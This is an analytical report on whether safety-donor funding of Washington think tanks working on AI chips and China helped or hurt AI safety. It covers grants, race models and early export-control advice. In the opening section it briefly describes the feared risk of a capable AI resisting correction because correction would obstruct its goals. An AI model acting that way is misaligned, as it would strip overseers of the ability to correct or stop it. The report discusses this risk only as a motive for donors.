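# Whether China-competition research by safety-funded think tanks helped or hurt AI safety

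## The question, the money and the chain of causes to be tested

Starting in 2019, Open Philanthropy, an American foundation concerned with catastrophic risk from advanced AI, funded much of Washington's research on AI, chips and China. Some of the researchers it funded later helped write the US export controls on AI chips. Supporters say this slowed a rival and made it possible for governments to oversee computing power. Critics say it fueled a race between the United States and China and used safety money to support hawkish policy.

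### Chips, controls and think tanks

An AI model like the ones behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly to improve the model's output, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Thousands of specialised chips in a data centre do this arithmetic in parallel. People in the field call this computing power *compute*, and adding more of it has long been one of the most dependable ways to make a model more capable. Running a finished model also takes chips, so a developer who cannot buy enough of them trains weaker models and serves fewer people.

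Unlike algorithms, chips are physical objects that can't be sent by email, and very few companies can make the best ones. The production of AI chips has several *chokepoints*, which are steps in a supply chain held by so few firms or countries that they can cut others off.

An *export control* is a rule that forbids selling listed goods or technology abroad without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules for goods with both civilian and military uses, and in October 2022 it applied them to advanced AI chips bound for China. The usual reason, given by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST, 2025), is that the processors used to train leading AI systems have both commercial and military uses. IST also warns that buyers still get controlled chips through loopholes, so it is hard to tell from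 a rule's text how many chips it stops.

Think tank staff study policy questions, publish reports and brief officials who, unlike them, can pass a law or refuse a licence. Open Philanthropy described the work in roughly these terms when it invited applications for a policy fellowship in 2021. Researchers also move between think tanks, congressional offices and federal agencies, so a donor who funds a researcher's early career may be funding a future official. In this report, a *safety-funded think tank* is one that gets a large share of its funding for AI work from donors concerned with catastrophic AI risk.

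Those donors most fear *loss of control*, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. One plausible extreme risk Open Philanthropy has listed is "the permanent disempowerment or extinction of humanity by misaligned AI", meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. The donors worry that a system good enough at planning would resist correction because correction would get in the way of its goals. The risk grows if developers cut safety work to be first, and the pressure to do so is known as *race dynamics*.

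Many of these donors have ties to *effective altruism* (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Some of its members prioritize AI risk, arguing that an AI catastrophe would outweigh almost any other harm that money could prevent.

### Who paid for what

Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz fund most of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends, according to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, chooses the recipients, but other organizations usually send the money, most often Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures.

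The largest recipient in this field is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* describes the $55 million it started with. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency. He later worked in the White House and then became president of RAND, a far larger and older research organisation, where Open Philanthropy also funded his plans. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* covers a gift of $10.5 million for Matheny to spend at his discretion, some of which went to a new centre for China studies. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence and foreign policy think tank, received money for AI governance. So did the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, for a project led by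 Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy.

The amounts below come from the funder's own pages, because other accounts differ. CSET announced its 2021 increase as $42 million, while Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* lists $38.92 million. The funder has also revised its own figures, changing the amount of a 2022 CNAS grant in April 2024. The date of a small 2021 CNAS grant comes from an aggregator's record, Longterm Wiki's *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI*.

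| Date | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET | $55,000,000 over five years | Launch of a think tank on security and emerging technology | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8,000,000 | General support | Good Ventures |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38,920,000 over three years | General support | Good Ventures |
| September 2021 | CNAS | $101,187 over 18 months | Working group of US, Russian, Chinese and European experts on the risks of military AI | Open Philanthropy |
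| January 2022 | Technology Policy Fellowship (later Horizon) | $2,869,940 | Training and placements in AI or biosecurity policy | Good Ventures |
| March 2022 | Carnegie (Sheehan) | $597,717 over two years | Research on international AI governance | Open Philanthropy |
| July 2022 | CNAS | $5,149,398 over three years | AI policy and governance | Good Ventures |
| After July 2022 | CNAS | $8,324,325 over three years | AI policy and governance | Good Ventures |
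| April 2023 | RAND | $5,500,000 | Policy training programme and research fund | Good Ventures |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10,500,000 | Training, graduate school, China studies centre, research fund | Good Ventures |
| April 2024 | RAND | $2,500,000 | Policy training programme and research fund | Good Ventures |
| After July 2024 | RAND | $6,000,000 | Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
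| March 2025 | IST | $240,597 | Proposals for better enforcement of chip export controls | Good Ventures |
| April 2025 | Carnegie (Sheehan) | $443,732 over two years | Research on international AI governance and frontier AI companies | Good Ventures |
| April 2025 | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $11,510,081 over two years | General support; the institute's subjects include compute governance | Good Ventures |
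| May 2025 | RAND | $2,500,000 | Training, graduate school, China studies centre, research fund | Good Ventures |
| Undated | Safe AI Forum | $1,167,513 in two grants | Work on AI policy | Good Ventures |

CSET's three grants total $101.9 million. The five RAND gifts total $27 million, which is a minimum because Open Philanthropy also supported RAND in July 2024. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* lists another $10 million from September 2025, but that money is for testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities and has no obvious connection with China. RAND as a whole does not depend on safety donors. By the figures in its *How We're Funded*, US federal agencies supplied about 71 per cent of its $469.7 million revenue in the 2025 fiscal year, so "safety-funded" can only describe part of its AI work.

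Only one row in the table lists export controls as its purpose, and at $240,597 it is one of the smallest. That figure understates the funding for work on competition with China, but the more than $100 million given to CSET overstates it, because CSET also studied subjects such as the supply of AI workers. General support lets the recipient choose its subjects, so the only way to find out what the money paid for is to read what the researchers wrote.

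The same funder also paid for cooperation with China. Its two grants for Sheehan's project, its two to the Safe AI Forum and its funding for the CNAS working group total about $2.3 million. MATS's *Safe AI Forum*, a description written for a research training programme, gives the forum's aim as international coordination against catastrophic AI risk, with a particular focus on China and the United States. CSET alone received about 44 times as much as these projects. That ratio exaggerates the imbalance, for the reason just given, but I would not expect any fair way of sorting the grants to show equal funding for the two sides.

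The fellowship is harder to place on either side. Of the 15 fellows in its 2022 cohort, five went to government offices, including the Pentagon's policy office and Senator Martin Heinrich's staff, and ten went to think tanks and other nonprofits, including CSET and Carnegie. Several worked on biosecurity. The programme then became the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Good Ventures gave Horizon a further $11.8 million, recorded for 2023 in the tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. Press critics viewed the placements less favourably, as in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

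### From a grant to a change in risk

A grant can only have helped or hurt AI safety through a series of five causes, and reaching a verdict requires a view on each.

1. The money changed what people researched. Dewey Murdick, Matheny's successor at CSET, said that the funding let researchers pursue the most important topics without short-term deliverables, which suggests that nobody ordered papers on chips. But a donor can shape a field by choosing whom to pay. In Open Philanthropy's *Funder-Initiated Startups* the foundation itself observed that young nonprofits "very often live or die by major funders' preferences". The open matter is how much of this research other donors, or the government, would have paid for anyway.

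2. The research changed policy, either through what officials read or through researchers who became officials. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes Matheny telling an internal RAND meeting in October 2023 that its analyses had "informed new export controls". That is direct testimony, but from the head of an organisation that likes to be influential, and a paper can inform a rule that officials were going to write regardless.

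3. The policy changed China's capability in AI. The proper comparison is with a China that could buy freely, which nobody can observe. Smuggling, Chinese-made chips and more efficient training methods all shrink the effect.

4. The policy, and the arguments made for it, changed how hard both countries race. Controls might push Beijing to spend more on its own chips. Talk of a Chinese threat might also give American companies a reason to resist regulation, or a comfortable lead might let them slow down.

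5. These changes altered the risk of catastrophe. A slower China makes the world safer if somebody uses the extra time for safety work, or if Chinese developers would have been the more careless ones. If American companies spend the lead on going faster, the gain may be nothing, or less than nothing.

The claim that the grants helped AI safety and the claim that they hurt it both require that the money changed the research and that the research changed policy. A defender who says the grants didn't start a race, because Washington would have imposed the controls anyway, can't also credit them with slowing China. Likewise, a critic who says the think tanks merely followed a hawkish consensus can't blame the grants for starting a race. Suppose there is an even chance that the money changed the research and, if it did, an even chance that the research changed the controls. The grants then deserve,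 in expectation, a quarter of the credit for any good the controls did and a quarter of the blame for any harm.

Of the two claimed benefits, slowing a rival requires that China's capability really fell, but making compute governable could work even if it did not. Compute governance means using control over chips and data centres to see, steer or limit AI development, and export licensing gives a government reason to learn who holds the chips and to build tools for checking. Some of those tools are *hardware-enabled mechanisms*, features built into or attached to a chip that report on or limit its use. Longview Philanthropy, another donor concerned with AI risk, has invited research on them. According to its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, a mechanism for export enforcement must identify the country a chip is in while keeping its precise location private. Supporters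 hope that similar checks could one day verify limits on dangerous AI development, in America as well as in China. For that to happen, somebody must build the tools and governments must choose to use them for safety.

The claimed harms are also distinct. The race could speed up even if the controls failed to slow China, which would be the worst combination. Open Philanthropy warned in 2019 that a single-minded pursuit of technological superiority could make arms-race risks much worse. The complaint that safety donors funded hawkish policy is about what else the money could have done, and how much trust the safety movement lost in Washington and Beijing through the association. That complaint could be right even if the funded papers never influenced any officials, because the donors would still have spent the money and the movement could still have lost trust.

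Much of the testimony on these questions comes from people with a stake in the answers. Helen Toner worked at Open Philanthropy before helping to found CSET, which she now runs. In CSET's *Letter from the Director* (2026), she calls the centre's early paper on AI chips "seminal". Zwetsloot was on CSET's founding team before starting Horizon. Open Philanthropy also funds people who favour cooperation with China, and some critics of the chip controls work at organisations it supports. People who receive grants can still be right, and a critic who argues against their funder's best-known policy success may deserve extra credence for doing so. Later sections disclose these ties where they bear on the evidence.

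## 2013 to 2019: The theory of AI races and the reasons for funding a security think tank

Five years before Open Philanthropy funded CSET, researchers had modelled how competition could make AI more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how many precautions a team would take if it badly wanted to build the first powerful AI. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University issued the paper as a technical report, and the journal *AI and Society* published it in 2016. The model is simple enough to work through by hand, and it yields a condition that chip controls would have to meet to make anyone safer.

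### The 2013 race model

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level. If that level is 0.7, there is a 70 per cent chance that the AI works and a 30 per cent chance of a disaster for everyone.

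Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's *enmity*, a number between 0 and 1. A team with enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities. Call the leader's advantage in capability *d*, the leader's safety level *s* and the enmity *e*. The laggard has two options:

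- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the laggard values that at 1 − *e*, so this option is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can cut its own precautions until it wins. To make up a gap of *d*, it must go just below a safety level of *s* − *d*. Its AI then works with roughly that probability, so this option is worth roughly *s* − *d*.

Cutting pays when *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. As long as that holds, the laggard cuts, the leader cuts in reply to stay in front, and the laggard faces the same choice again. The cutting stops when

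**winner's safety = lead ÷ enmity**

If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the cutting never starts and safety stays at 1.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same result, with the lead measured between the top two teams. Their formula for average risk also agrees with it. When two teams' capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, the average gap is a third of that maximum. The formula puts the chance of disaster at 1 minus the ratio of this average gap to the enmity, provided the maximum is below the enmity. The game has other stable outcomes with even less safety, because a team that will lose anyway gives up nothing by being reckless. The formula gives the risk in the safest stable outcome, which is also where two teams end up if they start at full safety and cut it step by step.

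The lead is in the same units as safety. A lead of 0.2 is one that the laggard could cancel by accepting 20 percentage points more risk than the leader. Some values from the formula:

| Lead | Enmity | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0% |

Suppose the United States starts in the top row and restricts chip exports, which raises its lead from 0.2 to 0.3. If nothing else changes, safety rises from 0.4 to 0.6. But if China sees the controls as an attempt to hold it down and enmity rises to 0.9, safety falls to 0.33, lower than before the controls. Because the lead grew by half, safety would stay at 0.4 if enmity also grew by half, to 0.75. In this model, then, controls help only if they raise the lead proportionally more than they raise enmity,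 except when the lead is already larger than enmity. In that case safety is at its maximum, and extra lead is only a buffer.

Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, but only the trailing team's enmity enters the derivation, because the leader prefers winning in any case. If the United States is ahead, the relevant enmity is China's, meaning how bad an American victory looks to China. American hostility towards China has no direct effect on safety in the model, though it may well provoke hostility in return. To lower enmity, Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, merging projects, agreeing on common aims and sharing technologies, which is the opposite of imposing export controls.

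They also found, to their surprise, that knowing the teams' capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. With two teams, enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere from 0 to 1, their formulas give a 50 per cent chance of disaster if neither team knows its own capability or the other's, and 67 per cent if both teams know both. This finding is relevant to think tanks as well as to controls, because CSET set out partly to measure China's progress in AI.

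"Racing to the Precipice" acknowledges several simplifications, such as equal enmity between all teams and a race that skips straight to its end. Leaving out the passage of time matters most for chip controls. Supporters usually say that a lead gives time for safety research, but nobody in the model does any research. A lead helps in the model only because catching up by skimping on safety becomes too risky for the team behind. The model also treats the lead and the enmity as fixed, although a single policy can change both.

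With more than two teams, only the gap between the top two affects the risk in the model. If the runner-up is another American company, a longer lead over China doesn't change that risk. The model also counts only the winner's AI going wrong as a disaster. Someone who believes that a Chinese victory would itself be a catastrophe therefore has a reason to want controls even where the formula shows that they raise the risk of an accident. Much of the later disagreement about controls is about how these two dangers compare.

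### What later models change

Robert Trager, a political scientist, and his co-authors dropped some of these assumptions. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) modelled a race in which the better performer is more likely to win but not certain to. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much more likely. A competitor with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time when decisiveness is 1, and 98 per cent of the time when it is 20. They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly increases the chance of winning.

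They also qualified the 2013 finding about knowledge. States that learn about each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and slash precautions. Except in highly decisive races, the first effect is stronger, so it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. This result is more favourable to research on Chinese AI than the 2013 one, and it rests on a more realistic comparison, because governments usually know how capable their own programmes are. Open Philanthropy helped pay for this work.

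The larger change comes from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in which narrowing the lead can raise or lower the danger. It models states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they have learned to make it safer. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is very weak, the laggard waits unless it catches up. If they are highly hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, it cuts corners on safety for a chance to win, and the danger to both falls if it catches up.

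In this model, unlike the 2013 formula, a longer lead can make things worse. Between bitter rivals, controls would be most dangerous if they left China behind but still able to win by taking risks. Judging the controls by either model requires knowing how far they set China back. This model also requires knowing whether a Chinese developer in second place would take those risks. Neither model can settle the matter by calculation, because no one has a scale for measuring enmity.

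Of these models, only the 2013 one existed when Open Philanthropy made the CSET grant. More recently, Katzke (2025) described a superintelligence race as a trust dilemma in which cooperation is achievable, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) repeated the warning that racing leaves less time for safety work.

### China's 2017 plan and the warning about race talk

The AI race became a political issue in 2017. China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That September, Russian president Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) credits his remark with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics. In the spring of 2018, a commentary in Defense One (2018) pointed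 out that the United States had no plan comparable to China's.

American companies and contractors soon made use of the Chinese plan. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to the plan's publication. The contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS published a sponsored article calling the contest at least as consequential as the space race. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The Transformer article discloses that the publication's main funder is Coefficient Giving, and it criticizes safety donors as well as industry. CSET did not exist until 2019, so its researchers cannot have started the talk of an AI race, though they could have made it more respectable or better informed.

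Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) in November 2017, within months of the Chinese plan. Both worked at Cambridge University, and Armstrong and colleagues had thanked Ó hÉigeartaigh for help with the 2013 model. Their paper was an early warning about two dangers that people tend to treat as one. An actual race could lead developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and could make conflict more likely. Describing AI as a race also carries risks, whether or not anybody is racing yet. They asked what AI researchers could do about this and looked for ways of describing AI that would encourage collaboration. The paper shared the best paper award at a 2018 conference on AI and ethics.

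The 2013 formula helps explain how talk alone could reduce safety, because developers act on the lead they believe they have. Suppose the true lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, so that the leader could choose a safety level of 0.6. If alarming reports convince it that the lead is only 0.1, it will choose 0.2. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) made a similar point in *AGI*, slides for a talk on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. Under the heading of how a race to AGI might emerge, the slides list the possibility of an unassailable lead and then "Beliefs matter".

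Others soon took up the argument. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines, cited the Cambridge paper and held that a race makes precautions less likely, whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality". Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at CNAS and part of the security establishment, wrote in Foreign Affairs (2019) that the real danger for each country was that the perception of a race would push everyone to rush out unsafe systems, not that the country would fall behind. Open Philanthropy funded his work the next year.

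All of this was reasoning about what could happen. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's five-page paper describes potential risks but gives no case of a developer who dropped a precaution because of something a politician said about China. Still, the paper had been available to funders of AI policy work for eleven months by January 2019.

### Why Open Philanthropy funded CSET

The foundation's published case for the grant relies on a different warning. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, wrote CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018) for the national security community. *Technology Roulette* argues mainly that "superiority is not synonymous with security". Militaries seek better technology partly to deter their enemies, but Danzig argued that deterrence does nothing to prevent accidents. New technologies are complex and opaque, interact in ways that no one planned, and soon spread to other countries.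 He therefore expected the pursuit of superiority to increase the risk that the military loses control of what it has made.

Danzig's idea of losing control was broader than an AI resisting correction. It included accidents, sabotage and "emergent effects", which arise from a whole system rather than any one part of it, as in his example of the First World War. He wanted the Pentagon to plan for such failures and to design systems that recover from them. He also wanted the United States to work with its opponents on reporting systems, shared controls, common contingency plans and treaties.

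Danzig did not ask the United States to stop seeking superiority, though, and part of his argument could support export controls. He expected technology to spread to countries with lower safety standards and less money for safety, which might well be a reason to slow the spread. But he also thought that proliferation almost always follows innovation closely. If he was right, controls are unlikely to hold for long.

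Open Philanthropy said it shared Danzig's view that people in security and foreign policy were often "overly focused on technological superiority". The emergent effects it feared included arms-race dynamics and first strikes by states afraid of losing their weapons if they waited. Open Philanthropy already had a stake in the report it was endorsing. It had funded outreach about *Technology Roulette*, and its list of grants includes money to CNAS for Danzig's work in 2017 and 2018.

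CSET's stated purpose was close to the opposite of what critics later accused it of. The foundation expected governments to act on AI more and more often, and it wanted the officials involved to hear from people who took accidents and arms races seriously. CSET would assess technology abroad, write briefings with practical policy options, and train people for key roles in government. The foundation's description of the grant mentions China only in the staff biographies, and elsewhere refers to "countries of interest to U.S. policy communities". According to the biographies, William Hannas had been the CIA's main analyst of Chinese science and technology at its open-source branch, and Helen Toner had lived in Beijing to study Chinese AI.

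Open Philanthropy listed four reservations:

- Useful advice might be impossible so early, when the risks of advanced AI were still speculative.
- By drawing attention to AI as a security matter, CSET might bring on premature regulation and so do harm.
- The case depended heavily on Jason Matheny's leadership, and the foundation would have to reconsider its support if he left.
- Any new organisation runs into problems, many of them unforeseen.

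The foundation's reservations did not include feeding a race with China. This is odd, because it had named arms-race dynamics as a danger of AI a few paragraphs earlier, and its second reservation describes most of the same mechanism. In both cases a think tank gets security officials interested in AI, and they respond with policies that make things worse. The foundation was worried about premature regulation. It did not mention that officials might use the research on Chinese AI and ignore the advice on accidents. Export controls are a form of regulation, so the worry covers them if read literally, but nothing in the text suggests that anyone had them in mind.

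The omission is weaker evidence of what the foundation's staff privately thought. CSET's people reviewed the text before publication, and it would have been awkward to say in a public announcement that a new Washington think tank might inflame relations with Beijing. The foundation may also have reasoned that officials would compete with China anyway and that safety-minded advisers could only improve matters. That was a defensible bet, but the foundation published no criteria for judging whether it was going wrong. The only reservation tied to a specific event concerned Matheny. He left for the White House in 2021, and the foundation renewed its support that August.

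### The 2020 review

Open Philanthropy was more explicit about competition, and about the chance of doing harm, in its 2020 review *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. The foundation said it supported advice to governments on issues such as "great power technology competition", and gave CSET and the Wilson Center, another Washington think tank, as examples. Competition between the great powers was part of the published reason for funding CSET by 2020 at the latest.

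The same review explains why this kind of work is hard to fund well. The foundation wrote that it often did not know whether achieving a policy goal would make the world better or worse, a problem it called "sign uncertainty". For example, stricter AI regulation in America and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might increase it by giving an advantage to states with lower safety standards and a less cooperative approach. The example does not name China, but this is the usual argument for caring which country leads in AI.

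A footnote gives the example of a $1 million grant with a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60 per cent chance of producing nothing, for an expected value of 40 units. If a third of those failures would instead do 100 units of harm, the chance of harm is 20 per cent and the expected value halves to 20 units. The foundation could tolerate many grants that achieved nothing, but it would often decline to pursue a goal that might backfire. By this arithmetic, the case for CSET should have included the risk of feeding a race, even if the staff thought that risk fairly small. The review does not work through that risk for CSET or any other grantee.

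Open Philanthropy took its model of success from the end of the Cold War. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for research on what might happen to Soviet nuclear weapons as the country broke up. Ash Carter, one of the researchers, briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar and then helped to draft their bill. The resulting programme spent hundreds of millions of dollars helping former Soviet states to secure and dismantle weapons, and by 2013 it had disposed of more than 7,600 warheads. This shows that donor-funded research can influence legislation within a year, through a researcher who helps write the law. The programme also relied on cooperation with a former enemy. Open Philanthropy cautioned that it was not comparing AI to loose warheads or calling for urgent arms control. It did not say what advice on great-power competition it hoped CSET would give. It explained that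 it had no concrete list of policy goals yet because its expectations about which ones would help were still changing a great deal.

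## 2019 to 2021: What the funded researchers wrote about chips and China

On 10 January 2019, in the month it launched, CSET answered the Commerce Department's request for comments on restricting exports of AI and other emerging technologies. It warned of the risks to security if democratic nations lost their lead in AI. Over the next two years, its researchers recommended leaving most AI software unrestricted and ending sales to China of the machines that make advanced chips, while continuing to sell it the chips themselves.

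### How chips are made and who holds each step

Engineers design a chip with specialised software, often licensing ready-made blocks from other firms. A factory, called a *fab*, then builds the chip in layers on a disc of silicon. For each layer, one machine deposits a film and another coats it with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate to print the circuit on the coating. Other machines etch the pattern into the film, clean it and flatten it. Some chips need dozens of these cycles. Workers then cut the disc into chips, test them and package them.

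Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021), in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, reckoned that making one chip often takes more than 1,000 steps and 70 or more border crossings. They estimated who held each step in 2019, assigning firms to the country of their headquarters:

| Step | Largest shares | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | United States 96% | under 1% |
| Licensed design blocks | United States 52%, Europe 43% | 2% |
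| Chip design | United States 47%, South Korea 19% | 5% |
| Silicon wafers | Japan 56%, Taiwan 16% | 4% |
| Fab equipment | United States 44%, Japan 29%, Europe 23% | 1% |
| Fabrication | United States 33%, South Korea 22%, Taiwan 19% | 7% |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | Taiwan 29%, United States 28% | 14% |

The fabrication figures cover every generation of chip. The industry names each generation, or *node*, by a length in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer chips. In 2020 only TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea made 5 nm chips, then the newest. China's most advanced chipmaker, SMIC, was three generations behind, making 14 nm chips in small quantities.

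Lithography was the tightest chokepoint, because it determines how small a circuit a fab can print. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that mass production at 5 nm requires. Only ASML and Nikon of Japan supplied the next most advanced type, argon fluoride immersion. An EUV machine has about 100,000 parts, and IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* puts its current price at nearly $400 million. ASML reportedly makes only 15 per cent of the machine itself, according to CSET's *Key Takeaways for "Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography"*, so a country trying to copy it would also need to copy a network of suppliers. Paul Triolo, an analyst at Eurasia Group, called EUV "harder than getting to the moon" in The Wire China's *The Chip Choke Point* (2021).

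Finished chips are easier to replace. Chinese firms could already design chips for the 7 nm node, and banning foreign chips creates customers for Chinese ones. Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, gave the example of the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer. Intel lost income when export controls stopped it from supplying its processors, and Chinese engineers gained experience by developing substitutes, possibly made on imported equipment. TaihuLight was the world's fastest computer for two years.

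EUV machines are difficult to smuggle because ASML made only a few dozen a year, each big enough to fill a room, and equipment makers usually help install what they sell. Money and blueprints would not be enough for China to build its own. After consulting experts, Saif Khan (2019) concluded in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States and its Allies* that China mainly lacked the know-how that engineers pick up on the job.

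### Restrict the machines, sell the chips

Khan's 2019 brief was cautious about how to use this advantage. He calculated that without foreign equipment Chinese fabs would eventually fall back to 90 nm at best, while leading AI chips needed 16 nm or smaller. But he also warned that equipment makers would lose revenue, that some might move abroad, and that controls "risk increasing tensions with China", which could retaliate. His reason for considering controls was to preserve the technological advantage of the United States and its allies, and did not involve AI accidents.

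Carrick Flynn was firmer two months later, in February 2020. He opposed new controls on general-purpose AI software, which companies already gave away, and thought existing rules were adequate for specialised military software. He thought controls on chipmaking equipment should be a high priority. He called AI chips "not yet a promising target" because he expected that controlling them first would push China to build its own industry, as it had with the TaihuLight supercomputer. Flynn wrote about American leadership, security and human rights, but he also left out accidents and loss of control.

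The same month, *Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk et al., 2020) proposed ten initiatives for the United States and its allies. Initiative 3, "Exploit hardware chokepoints", called for equipment controls with the Netherlands and Japan, and for an agreement with Taiwan and South Korea on the terms for selling AI chips to China. Its five authors, who included Tarun Chhabra, were mainly concerned that authoritarian governments would use AI for surveillance and censorship. They also wanted common safety standards for military AI, and warned that competitors might rush systems into use without adequate testing. But in the passage on chokepoints, they did not ask whether controls would add to the rush.

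In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, published by the Brookings Institution in April 2020, Khan and Flynn (2020) estimated that strict equipment controls could cut China's share of world fab capacity from 15.2 to 10.6 per cent. With more weight given to advanced chips, its share would fall from 3 to 0.2 per cent, which they thought would effectively end China's hope of competing in advanced chips for the foreseeable future. They still wanted democracies to sell China chips for peaceful commercial use, refusing only its military and surveillance agencies. They argued that Chinese companies would have less reason to buy from Chinese fabs if they could buy good chips abroad. Keeping China dependent was meant to give democracies leverage over its weapons development and human rights.

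In August 2020, Buchanan (2020), in *The AI triad and what it means for national security strategy*, summarized modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." He offered these three ingredients as a framework for national security decisions. The framework makes chips, the physical part of the triad, a natural focus, but it does not show that restricting them is wise.

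Khan's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (January 2021) was the most detailed plan. Khan put three goals in order. The allies should first slow the building of Chinese fabs and, if that failed, slow Chinese chip design. If either worked, China would still need foreign chips, which the allies could then refuse to particular users. Khan wanted officials to deny licences for the key equipment by default, because the existing case-by-case reviews usually ended in approval. Khan, Chhabra and Buchanan all later took jobs in the Biden administration.

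Khan also compared different cutoffs for the equipment controls. Blocking equipment for chips at 45 nm and below would leave Chinese fabs making chips about 25 times as costly as 5 nm ones, but it would put at stake a Chinese equipment market projected at $9.6 billion in 2021. With a cutoff at 16 nm, the chips would be five times as costly and the market at stake would be $1.1 billion. He called 45 nm the boldest option and expected a cutoff at 28 or 16 nm to stay effective for longer. He also suggested using some of the restrictions as leverage, by offering China looser controls if it ended its chip subsidies.

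The plan depended on selling chips to China. Private Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, while state subsidies to China's own chip industry were about $15 billion. Khan warned that broad controls on chips "could severely and irreparably harm" the American industry by cutting off that income. A US rule in October 2022 restricted chipmaking equipment, but it also blocked sales of the most capable AI chips to ordinary Chinese companies. Khan had described many of the rule's tools but had argued against using them so broadly. One of them extended controls to chips made abroad with American equipment, and the United States had already used it against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020.

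Under the controls proposed in the early advice, a Chinese AI company could have gone on buying Nvidia's best chips, so the controls would have done little at first to lengthen the American lead in AI models. Beijing would still have seen its advanced fabs stagnate or shrink. In the terms of the 2013 race model, hostility might have risen early while the lead stayed about the same. Washington would have gained the power to cut off a dangerous project later, but that power helps safety only if some government is willing to use it for that purpose.

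Some in Washington doubted that controls would work. CSIS's *Managing Semiconductor Exports to China* argued that the United States could not stop China from making basic chips, just as it had not stopped Japan or Korea, and that overly broad restrictions would hurt America more than China. Khan agreed with much of this objection to broad controls, but his plan depended on a narrower claim about advanced equipment.

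### Where safety came in

Khan made one proposal that people worried about losing control of AI would find familiar. In a one-page box headed "An AI Governance Proposal", he suggested that the allies first require reports on who was buying AI chips, which types and how many. They could then restrict developers whose unsafe or unethical work might prompt "a race to the bottom compromising safety in advanced systems". Elsewhere he argued that refusing chips to the Chinese state and military would "preempt arms races".

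The box takes up one page in a main text of about 33, and the example in its endnote is a foreign government using AI to find security holes for cyberattacks, not an AI that escapes its makers' control. Khan also gave a section to China's possible responses, where he considered export bans on raw materials, a bigger push for self-sufficiency in chips and penalties for foreign companies. He judged drastic action unlikely because it would drive supply chains out of China. He did not consider whether Chinese AI developers might respond by taking more risks, the response that matters most in the race models.

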